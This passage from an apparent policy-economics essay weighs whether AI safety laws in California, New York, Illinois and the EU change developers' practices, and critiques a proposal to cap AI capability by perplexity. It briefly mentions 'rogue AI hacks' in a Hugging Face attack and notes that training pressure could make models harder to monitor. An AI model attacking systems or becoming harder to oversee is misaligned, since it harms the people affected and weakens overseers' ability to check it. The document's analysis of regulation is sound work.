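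There is less sign of such pressure on AI developers. A legal guide on Mondaq advises businesses that use AI models to consider contracts requiring the developer to hand over its safety documents. If large customers required this, a developer without such documents would lose sales. But the guide offers no evidence that customers follow this advice or would refuse a model whose documents were poor.

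### Laws as deadlines

In the model, a legal deadline raises p. If the firm is certain it must have the practice in three years, waiting costs $1.65 million, so it adopts now. If it thinks there is an even chance that legislators will postpone or repeal the rule, waiting costs $0.82 million, so it waits. It adopts early only if it is at least 61 percent sure the deadline will hold.

AI developers have had reason to doubt regulatory deadlines. The European Union has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In the United States, the Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes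 a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge the state laws in court. A company that prepares early for a rule that is then postponed is left with costs that its rivals avoided.

Some deadlines have held. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). That threshold is about 16 times the computation in the earlier retraining example, which used a 70-billion-parameter model. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), these developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, and face penalties of up to $1 million per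 violation.

The law's revenue threshold exempts young firms, which are the most likely to fail before a safety practice matters. But a startup that grows past the threshold may be legally required to add practices it skipped at the beginning. The law thus allows firms to delay adoption during their early years, when Meta's experience suggests that data records are easiest to keep.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds the act's scope and main duties largely identical to those of California's law, though New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider this convergence more important than the differences. New York gives developers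 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither state requires outside audits. According to CSIS, earlier drafts in both states required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement before the bills became law. California developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. In 2026, Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory through SB 315. Of the three laws, SB 315 is the best for studying changes in practice, because developers can't comply with it just by publishing a document.

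In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. To show that they comply, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and any updates. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

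The firm with p = 0.3 saves $0.51 million by waiting, so a $1 million fine deters it only if it expects at least a 51 percent chance of paying. A $15 million fine, which is 3 percent of $500 million, deters it if it expects a chance of about 3.4 percent or more. Even a chance that small is not assured, since the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

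### Whether practice has changed

The laws have made documents more common and more uniform, but it is hard to find a safety practice that a developer began because of them. One reason is that legislators mostly wrote into law what leading companies already did. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". Such a law can stop leading developers from abandoning a practice and may push slower ones to catch up, but it requires little new of the leaders.

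The documents also provide limited evidence of what developers do in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and vague wording often made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scoring was done before SB 53 took effect, so repeating it could show whether the law has made commitments more precise, though not whether any company had run the tests.

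The Hugging Face attack was an early test of the reporting rules, and they did poorly. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, quotes him urging the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The attack came shortly before those powers took effect, so it is a fairer test of California's rules than of Europe's.

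Developers changed their practices more visibly after a model's capabilities became apparent. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let a US government centre evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. No law required this, and an executive order in June kept such access voluntary. The agreements commit the companies to more than publishing a framework, but they don't show how thorough the evaluations are or whether a bad result would stop a launch.

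California will start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in 2027. The summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so researchers will be able to count incidents but not compare companies that adopted a practice early with those that adopted it late.

### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a direct answer to competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the two main principles are that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

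In the two-developer example, such a rule would lead both firms to adopt instead of wait, saving each $0.15 million. It would also avoid the problem with fixed dates, because the deadline would depend on when a lab reached the capability. A lab that progressed quickly would have to finish its safeguards sooner or stop until they were ready.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability qᵢ to each token that actually came next, then over N tokens

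perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is simple and takes little compute. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at acting on a computer without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do.

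The first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible test, but perplexity does not measure it. Heavy training pressure on a model's written reasoning could make the model harder to monitor without changing its perplexity.

Enforcement is a larger gap. In the example, a developer that secretly breaks the agreement while its rival keeps it saves $0.25 million, so the agreement is stable only if each developer expects to lose more than that by cheating. Constantin says that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

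Their wider record on regulation is mixed. In September OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. But Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman had been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry favours. The proposal may still be sincere, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want a rule that it would not follow alone.

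A legislature could impose the missing penalty. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to set "speed limits" for AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). If it passes, developers will again have to judge whether the deadline will hold.
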